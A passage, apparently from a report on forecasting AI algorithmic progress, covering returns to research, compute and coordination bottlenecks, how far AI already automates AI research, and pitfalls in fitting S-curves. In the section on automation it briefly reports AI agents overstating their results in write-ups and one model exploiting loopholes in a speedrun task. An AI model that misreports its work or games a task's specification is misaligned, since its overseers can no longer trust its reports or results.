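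Much of the evidence on r goes back to Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*. They used the fuller form found in *GATE*, with β (equal to 1 − φ) in place of its φ:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here, I is current research effort, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The returns to research are r = λ/β, which matches the earlier formula when λ is 1.

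For each of four areas of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over at most one or two decades. They measured research effort by counting the authors who published in each area. One growth rate cannot determine three parameters, so they started with a very broad range of possible values and used the data to narrow it.

| Area | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval |
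|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for logic-puzzle solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) excludes values below 1. The input for that row is also unusually rough, because Erdil and colleagues combined the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware with a paper's finding that software had contributed at least as much as hardware.

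Erdil and colleagues' best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose volunteers test proposed changes on a shared network. They had 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of tests. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1. Doubling the number of tests sped up progress by about 31%, and doubling efficiency slowed further percentage gains by about 28%.

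A common shortcut estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish, efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. As with the exponents calculated from AI staff numbers, the shortcut can make r too high when steady growth began only recently. With the fitted r, 23% annual growth in tests could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year.

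More data does not always help separate λ from β. Erdil and colleagues estimated r at about 0.25 for the US economy, using 67 years of productivity figures. But researcher numbers and productivity had risen together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that the record was worth only about three independent observations for telling the two parameters apart. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that researcher numbers had no effect on productivity. They could reject it for Stockfish, but warned that the causation might run both ways, because volunteers may run more tests when progress looks promising.

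In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill later extended the estimates to language models. They first measured effort by the number of published papers on language processing. Their central estimate of r was higher than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and the entire 90% interval was above 1.

Then they tried a measure based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its computing budget had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave computation a weight of two-thirds, because they estimated that it made up about that share of research spending. In natural logarithms, the calculation is

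r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

where 1.1 is the growth rate of training efficiency, or threefold a year. The same two researchers thus get returns on either side of 1 depending on how they count effort.

The count of language papers leaves out work on computer vision, which inspired the residual connections in Transformers, and OpenAI's figures leave out academic research. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than that of AI companies, so including it would raise r. But academic ideas may contribute little at the scale of the largest models, in which case leaving them out matters less.

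A bigger weakness for learning to learn is that the estimates for AI rely on average growth rates. Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady software progress, although they thought reasoning models might have sped it up. An average can show whether r was above 1 over a period, but not whether r changed during it. A high estimate of r is a reason to expect acceleration from AI research, but it is not evidence of a learning-to-learn effect.

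Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the equation works far outside the conditions in which economists developed it. Research inputs in a whole economy grow by a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply them by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also represents better AI as more researchers, though people usually imagine smarter ones, and even an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2 would not achieve much.

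Ho and Whitfill therefore propose retraining models with old and new data to find out how much of the gain comes from data. A large share would make a runaway feedback loop less likely. They also suggest giving randomly chosen teams different computing budgets and comparing their progress, and testing whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. They accept that this last test needs as much computation as a leading company's training run, which few organisations can afford. One commenter on the post doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine learning research, and suggested studying what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as poor generalisation or an inability to keep learning on the job.

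### When experiments are the bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If the number of chips stays fixed, a growing population of AI researchers has to share the same amount of computation for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill work out the effect with a standard production formula:

effort = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

K is computation for experiments and L is research labour. If K stays fixed and L grows in proportion to efficiency A, effort grows only as A^(1/3). In the feedback model, dS/dt becomes S^(r/3), so growth accelerates only if r exceeds 3. Equivalently, we can divide each estimate of r by three and keep the threshold at 1. The medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning then drop to about 0.5.

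In this formula extra labour always helps a little. A stricter version puts a limit on how much it can help:

effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the L term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and effort levels off at K × (½)^(1/ρ). *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out this argument with a ρ of −0.2, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. With equal weights, the formula gives 2^5, or 32.

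That limit depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 4 if ρ is −0.5 and rises to about 1,000 if ρ is −0.1. It falls to about 8 if ρ stays at −0.2 but computation gets a weight of two-thirds. The post quotes Epoch AI as saying it knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other in AI research. Even a 30-fold limit would allow four months of research to produce what takes ten years at today's pace, so this kind of bottleneck can prevent endless acceleration while still allowing a very large one.

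There are two main replies. One is that researchers can need fewer experiments if they design them better, so that labour partly replaces computation. The other is that better training methods reduce the computation each experiment needs. If training efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models to a given level, so K also grows with efficiency and the threshold returns to r = 1.

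The second reply works for experiments that need a fixed level of performance, but not for those that need a fixed amount of computation. A team that wants to know whether a method works in a training run of 10^25 operations has to use about that much computation, however efficient its methods have become. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that add most to capabilities at scale also take the most computation to find and test. The Transformer, whose advantage depends on scale, is the obvious example. Experiments that use little computation can therefore help with the smaller gains, but the largest may still require more chips.

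### Dividing research among many workers

The difficulty of dividing up research could limit progress, as could a shortage of chips. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models ignore this difficulty. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team adds nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and then combine the results.

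The λ in Erdil and colleagues' equation allows for some duplicated research, but the equation still implies that enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in any amount of time. Trammell's counterexample is doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to build and test one round of changes before they can plan the next. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, so how fast they can work depends partly on their tools.

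Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example. In the model, useful research effort is the smaller of raw effort and the amount that current tools can coordinate. If the tools improve at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual feedback result holds. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

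The feedback model can illustrate these outcomes with useful effort set to A^p instead of A, where p is below 1 if coordination falls behind. The growth rate of efficiency is then r × S^(rp−1). Every row below uses r = 1.3.

| p | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate when S has grown tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 2.59 |
| 0.9 | 1.30 | 1.92 |
| 0.77 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.6 | 1.30 | 0.78 |

A forecaster who knew that r was 1.3 still could not say whether growth would accelerate. But if r is below 1, the limit does not change the conclusion. In Trammell's model, too, if algorithms have historically improved more slowly than research effort has grown, they will not produce an explosion with a fixed stock of inputs.

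Researchers can't run every possible experiment at once, however many chips they have. A model with 10 trillion parameters has at least 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far more than anyone could store, let alone try. Researchers have to choose which experiments to run, and they need the results of earlier ones to choose well. Each training run is also a long series of steps that must happen in order. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each run.

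AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy doesn't need years of education because it starts with everything the others know, and copies can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, after which the limit on that number applies again. But copies of today's models make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers may eventually be able to build AI teams more varied than human ones.

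Trammell lists other ways automation could speed up research. One of them, AI systems developing better "research taste" (judgement about which ideas to try), blurs the line between feedback and learning to learn. If we count a system with twice the judgement as two researchers, the improvement appears as extra effort and the exponent stays the same, but if we count hours or computation, it appears as a higher exponent. Either method is valid, but an analyst has to use the same one throughout the record.

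Trammell proposes measuring the limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to improve the NanoGPT speedrun. The current limit would be the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Repeating the trial with better coordination software would show how quickly the limit moves. Every group would start from the same record and work for the same time, so the result would depend less on good ideas becoming scarcer as the record improves.

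### How much of the research AI does now

The feedback model assumes that AI does all the research. Today's systems do a large part of one activity, programming. Anthropic reports in *When AI Builds Itself* that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its products (summarised in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). Clark (2026) writes in *Automating AI Research* that AI systems have automated a major component of AI research and sped up everyone who works on it.

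The share of code that AI writes does not measure how much it speeds up research. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time programming, and AI takes over 80% of that work without using any human time. Each project then takes 68% as long as before, so research runs about 1.5 times as fast. Automating the remaining code would raise this only to 1.7, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. For research to go much faster, AI also has to choose questions, design experiments and interpret results.

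In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested for these skills at Epoch AI in October 2026. They asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's gain, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

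Two newer models did better but still did not match the human method. Their training had already covered that method, so their scores are weaker evidence of how well they can invent one. Owen and Bye's test also compares the agents with a single published success. Human researchers starting on the same problem with the same budget would often have failed too, and without their average score we cannot convert 15% into a share of a researcher's work.

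*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a separate trial that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 and allowed each agent six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing time. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

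The agents read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They were much worse at deciding which idea deserved a week of computation and at abandoning ideas that had failed. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000, and one stopped seven hours early even though its own reviews had never recommended acceptance. More money would not have helped much, so judgement limited them more than computation did.

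Agents do far better when a computer can check the result. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that an AI system made a piece of AlphaFold's chip-level code more than 15% faster than the best human version. Expert programmers found that the system used a strategy similar to the best humans' but carried it out better. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* covers a contest to train an image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. Of the three models, Claude Fable 5 sped up the training the most and also exploited loopholes in the task the most.

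Companies have also begun to give AI longer stretches of work. The Memo, a newsletter, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on its own. Sol also scored about 58% on OpenAI's index of self-improvement skills, 16 points more than GPT-5.5. In July 2026 the company Weco announced that its agent had rebuilt its own research software over eight days without supervision, which Weco called the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement. Weco's result is closer to learning to learn than to extra effort, since better research software should let the same model learn more from each experiment. But it would show a rising exponent only if the rebuilt agent made faster progress on new problems with the same computation, and kept doing so after further rounds of rebuilding.

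Developers' safety assessments suggest that full automation has not arrived. FutureSearch notes that Google DeepMind's autumn 2026 documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the thresholds for automating and for accelerating AI research as not reached. The feedback loop is therefore partly in place, but people still make many of the decisions that progress depends on.

A finer measure would track individual tasks over time. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it. If companies also published how long people spend on each task, outsiders could estimate how much effort AI contributes and recalculate the exponent with that effort included.

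## Making the forecast when several curves fit

Until companies publish such figures, several curves will usually fit the efficiency record about equally well. The choice of curve makes little difference to a one-year forecast, but it can change a ten-year forecast by a factor of 50.

### Three forecasts from one starting rate

Suppose training efficiency is currently tripling every year. The simplest forecast holds that rate constant. A constant-learning forecast sets a ceiling at 100,000 times today's efficiency and assumes that researchers close the same share of the remaining logarithmic distance to it every year. A mixed forecast applies the mixed learning model to the logarithm of efficiency, with the same ceiling and a λ of 0.3. These parameters are illustrative, not estimates.

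After t years the constant rate gives 3^t, and constant learning gives

A = 100,000^(1 − e^(−0.0954t))

where 0.0954 is the γ that makes growth start at threefold a year. The table shows efficiency relative to today.

| Years from now | Constant rate | Constant learning | Mixed learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 18 | 59 |
| 5 | 243 | 79 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 2,200 | 270 | 8,200 |
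| 10 | 59,000 | 1,200 | 42,000 |
| 15 | 14 million | 6,400 | 88,000 |

The mixed curve stays above the constant-rate curve for about nine and a half years, then drops below it because it has little room left under the ceiling. Learning to learn is therefore a reason to forecast a larger gain than a constant rate implies at five years and, if the ceiling is right, a smaller one at fifteen. A 1,000-fold gain arrives after 5 years on the mixed curve, 6.3 years at a constant rate and 9.6 years with constant learning.

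The ceiling matters even more than the choice of curve. The next table keeps the mixed model, the threefold start and a λ of 0.3, and changes only the ceiling.

| Ceiling | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 3.2 | 11 | 185 | 820 |
| 100,000-fold | 3.3 | 13 | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| 10 million-fold | 3.4 | 15 | 2,900 | 1.4 million |
| 1 trillion-fold | 3.5 | 17 | 13,000 | 1.8 billion |

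With a ceiling of 1,000-fold, the mixed forecast is below the constant rate's 243 within five years, even though it starts by accelerating.

### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling or the peak

After one year, the forecasts in the last table differ by about 10%, although their ceilings differ by a factor of a billion. After two years they differ by a factor of 1.6, and a measurement of AI efficiency can easily be off by that much.

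*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that the start of an S-curve contains plenty of information about how fast a process grows but very little about what will slow it. Sometimes even perfect early data would not help. For example, a process might grow by a steady percentage until it reaches half its ceiling, and only then begin to slow. Two such processes with ceilings of 2 and 5 can follow exactly the same path until they reach 1.

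Noise in real data also tends to make fitted S-curves level off too early and too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes a study of 35,000 S-curves fitted to simulated data and warns that a fitted curve will level off as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse.

Marketing researchers Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) measured the problem for the Bass equation, which has the same form as the mixed learning model. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, they fitted the equation to data on twelve innovations and tracked how the estimates changed as they added later observations. For every 10% rise in the number of adopters so far, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, the imitation coefficient (corresponding to λ) fell by about 10%, and the coefficient for independent buyers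 (corresponding to γ) rose by about 15%.

Simulated products that followed the Bass equation showed about the same drift, so the fitting method alone can cause it. With the kind of data marketers usually have, the estimated ceiling and γ's counterpart can each be 20% too low, and λ's counterpart can be 30% too high.

This bias would lead a forecaster to overestimate the learning-to-learn effect and underestimate the room for improvement. A ceiling that is 20% too low on the logarithmic scale turns a 100,000-fold improvement into a 10,000-fold one, and a true λ of 0.3 could appear as 0.39. Forecasters can't apply a standard correction, because *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction, depending on how skewed the diffusion curve is.

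Sandberg and colleagues note that fitted S-curves tend to place the peak in growth close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. Forecasters can check for both tendencies. In a series of log efficiency, doubling the level squares the gain, so if efficiency has risen 1,000-fold since the series began, the fitted ceiling will tend to be near a million-fold, whatever the true one is. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the peak as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth starts to slow sharply very early.

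Forecasts of oil production show how badly and how well the method can work. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have since predicted an imminent peak many times, but production kept rising. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a curve only to US oil extracted in the traditional way, using data that cover 85% of the curve. This leaves an uncertainty of only 2.8% in the ceiling and three months in the date of the peak. An AI forecast that needed that much data could be made only when 15% of the curve remained.

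### What could set a ceiling on AI efficiency

A forecaster cannot estimate the ceiling from the efficiency record, so the estimate needs another basis. One possible limit is the part of the cost that learning does not reduce. If that part is a share 1 − α of the initial cost, as in Ouassou and colleagues' version of the curve, efficiency can rise at most by a factor of 1/(1 − α). If 99% of a cost can disappear, the ceiling is 100-fold. A ceiling of 100,000-fold requires better methods to eventually remove all but 0.001% of today's training cost.

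*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, uses a different kind of reference point, the human brain. It estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations and assumes that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with about 10^29. If each operation were equally useful, the gap would be 100,000-fold, or 5 orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders because people spend little of their lives in focused study and brains evolved within biological limits. The total is 9 to 15 orders, with a midpoint of 12.

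Forethought calls this a rough note, and the result depends heavily on its first step, an assumption about GPT-6 made before that model existed. Starting from a model trained with 10^27 operations would shrink the gap with the brain from 100,000-fold to 1,000-fold. The estimate also concerns what is physically possible, and progress could slow long before reaching that limit because the remaining improvements are too hard to find.

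Training-cost efficiency can improve further than training efficiency because hardware can improve too. Forethought estimates that chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient with current technology, and about a million times more efficient near Landauer's limit, the physical minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. But energy is only part of the cost of computation, so a forecaster can't convert these figures directly into a price forecast.

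Epoch AI treated the ceiling as uncertain in the 2023 Direct Approach model. For each simulation, the model draws a ceiling from a probability distribution based on a poll of Epoch's own staff. The median is about 160,000 times the 2023 level, close to the ceiling in the illustrative example, but the 80% range runs from about 180-fold to more than a trillion-fold. The model then applies the formula

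A = L × (1 − e^(−v/L))

where L is the ceiling and v is what efficiency would be at a constant growth rate.

This cap has almost no effect until efficiency gets close to the ceiling. With threefold annual growth and a ceiling of 100,000, it gives 243 after five years, the same as with no ceiling, and about 45,000 after ten. With the same starting rate and ceiling, constant learning gives 79 after five years and 1,200 after ten. Two forecasters who agree on the starting rate and the ceiling can therefore differ nearly 40-fold after ten years because they disagree about how early progress starts to slow.

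A ceiling on efficiency gains also needs a start date, because gains made since then reduce how much remains. Epoch's median estimate leaves room for a further 6,000-fold gain if efficiency has tripled every year in the three years since 2023, but only about 160-fold if it has grown tenfold a year.

### New methods that restart the curve

A field's efficiency can keep rising past the ceiling of any single method. In an invented example, each new method can raise efficiency by at most 100-fold. Efficiency grows threefold a year at first, and growth then slows as in constant learning. After three years, efficiency has risen 10.5-fold and growth has dropped to 1.7-fold a year. If researchers find a new method every three years that keeps the earlier gains and starts again at threefold a year, efficiency grows by an average of 2.2-fold a year and rises about 130,000-fold in 15 years.

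Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) propose a similar explanation for AI capabilities in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They treat capability as the product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. They fitted this model to METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and found that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and that the inflection point for reasoning was June 2026. On this view, capability will level off unless developers make another breakthrough of similar size.

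Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several S-curves keeps growing until the last one levels off. In the proof's simplified model, every method is already growing at the start, so the percentage growth rate can only fall as the methods level off one after another. But in their fitted model, reasoning contributes nothing until someone introduces it, so its arrival can raise the growth rate for a while. Anyone fitting a single mixed learning curve would mistake that rise for a learning-to-learn effect.

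Past efficiency data can't show when the next breakthrough will come. Ge and colleagues accept this and leave the question to experts in the field. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the largest gains come from scale-dependent improvements, limits on computation would reduce the benefit of existing methods and also make new ones harder to discover. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought treats scale dependence as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to how much progress remains. A forecaster who expects chip supply or investment to stall should therefore assume both slower growth in experience and a lower chance of a restart.

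### Scoring and weighting the curves

A forecaster should first test every curve by hindcasting, using full probability distributions, not just central forecasts. A simple score is the logarithm of the probability density that a curve assigned to the value later observed. This is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A curve with a narrow band scores well if the observed value falls inside the band and very badly if it falls far outside.

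Extra parameters are worth adding only if they improve predictions of held-out data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses proper scoring rules to compare ways of estimating METR's time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's original method gives each AI its own slope relating task length to success. A version with one slope for all AIs did better on 11 of 12 scores. A flexible curve shared by all the AIs did better still, whereas METR's earlier attempt with a separate flexible curve for each AI had brought no improvement. The extra flexibility helped only when the curve was estimated from all the AIs' data together. The comparison held out some of the results rather than later dates, so it shows how to score competing curves but doesn't test their forecasts.

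When Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to their diffusion model for six innovations to try to correct its errors, the estimates became less stable.

Hindcasting already penalises needless flexibility. If the series is too short to hold anything back, a forecaster can use the corrected Akaike criterion, a standard formula that adds a penalty of

2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

for k parameters and n observations. A constant rate has three parameters: the starting level, the rate and the size of the noise. The mixed model has five, because it replaces the rate with γ, λ and the ceiling. With eight observations, the penalties are 12 and 40, so the mixed model wins only if it makes the data more than a million times as likely. With 40 observations, 13 times is enough.

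A forecaster can avoid some of this penalty by taking a parameter from outside evidence. DecisionPro's technical note on the Bass model treats the ceiling as known and estimates only the other two parameters. Sandberg and colleagues instead estimated the ceiling, using five noisy points from a curve whose true ceiling was 1. Over 500 trials, the average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it, although single trials still varied widely. For AI, it makes sense to fit the other parameters under several plausible ceilings and report how much the forecast changes.

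The forecaster then weights the remaining curves by multiplying each curve's prior weight by the probability it gave to the held-out data, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If two curves predict the same data, their relative weights stay as the forecaster set them. Years of steady growth therefore cannot change the relative weights of a million-fold ceiling and a trillion-fold one. A forecaster who expects AI systems to take over most of the research should also include a separate curve for that feedback.

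Suppose a forecaster gives the constant rate a weight of 50%, because constant trends have worked well for other technologies, the mixed curve 30%, and constant learning 20%. These weights are a judgement. Averaging the logarithms of the three projected gains with these weights gives a gain of about 300-fold after five years.

The band around that figure has to include uncertainty about today's growth rate. In logarithms,

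total variance = average variance within the curves + variance between the curves

The variance between the three curves is 0.8. To estimate the variance within them, the forecaster can use the 95% interval of 1.8- to 6.3-fold a year that Ho and colleagues found for language models. This variance is about 2.6 over five years, if we assume that an error in today's rate affects all three curves equally. The combined 80% range is then about 28-fold to 3,100-fold, before allowing for new shocks.

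About three-quarters of that variance comes from uncertainty about today's rate, so over five years, measuring current progress better would help more than choosing a better curve. If the estimate of today's rate is less certain, the forecast range becomes too wide to be much use. Anson Ho's personal 80% interval, from the Epoch AI survey, is 2- to 50-fold a year. Even if the rate stays constant, that implies a gain of between 32-fold and about 300 million-fold after five years.

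Finally, the forecaster should say in advance what results would change the weights on the curves. In the illustrative example, a gain of more than 40-fold over the next three years would favour the mixed curve over the constant rate, and a gain of less than 22-fold would favour constant learning. But if the standard error of the measured gain is a factor of 1.65, even a gain of exactly 59-fold, as the mixed curve predicts, would multiply the odds of that curve against the constant rate by only 3.4. A gain of 1,000-fold after five years would multiply those odds by about 55. Either result would be evidence of learning to learn only if research effort had grown no faster than the forecaster assumed.

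### Common errors and how to spot them

When a forecaster fits an S-curve to absolute efficiency, the doubling times get longer from the start, even while the curve is getting steeper. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half its initial value by the inflection point. The steep early section may lead a forecaster to conclude that efficiency will double faster and faster, which they can check by calculating the doubling times from the fitted curve.

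Fitting absolute levels can also make a slowdown appear too early. Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to the absolute values of METR's time horizons and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its curve to logarithms, so the comparison on absolute levels favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Squared errors in minutes also depend almost entirely on the latest models. Missing GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by 10% adds 188 to the total, while overestimating GPT-4's 4 minutes by 100% adds only 16. If the better-fitting curve changes with the scale, the result reflects the scoring method more than the course of AI progress.

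That S-curve has its inflection point in June 2025, when the horizon was below the 2 hours 17 minutes that GPT-5 reached in August. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so the implied ceiling was roughly four and a half hours at most. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached about five hours by January 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR employee. Nguyen and Fithian, using data up to May 2026, found that growth still looked exponential.

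The two-part model, with separate curves for base models and reasoning, has not failed in the same way, because its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026. Even after that, METR's current tasks may not be able to show which forecast is right, because METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

An uneven measuring scale can also make progress appear to accelerate. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Progress would seem to speed up while AIs moved through the easier range. A sign of this error is that different groups of AIs speed up at the same level on the scale rather than on the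 same date.

Forecasters can test whether a fitted ceiling merely follows the data by removing the last year of observations and refitting the curve. If the ceiling and the peak both move back with the end of the series, they are mostly products of the fitting. Forecasters can similarly test a rising exponent by refitting with a different starting stock of experience, as in the Stanford-B curve.

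Forecasters can also err when combining the curves. With the weights used above, averaging the five-year efficiency figures directly gives about 440-fold instead of 300-fold, because the fastest curve dominates. The gap between the two averages grows with the spread of the forecasts, so a combined forecast close to its most optimistic curve is a sign of this mistake.
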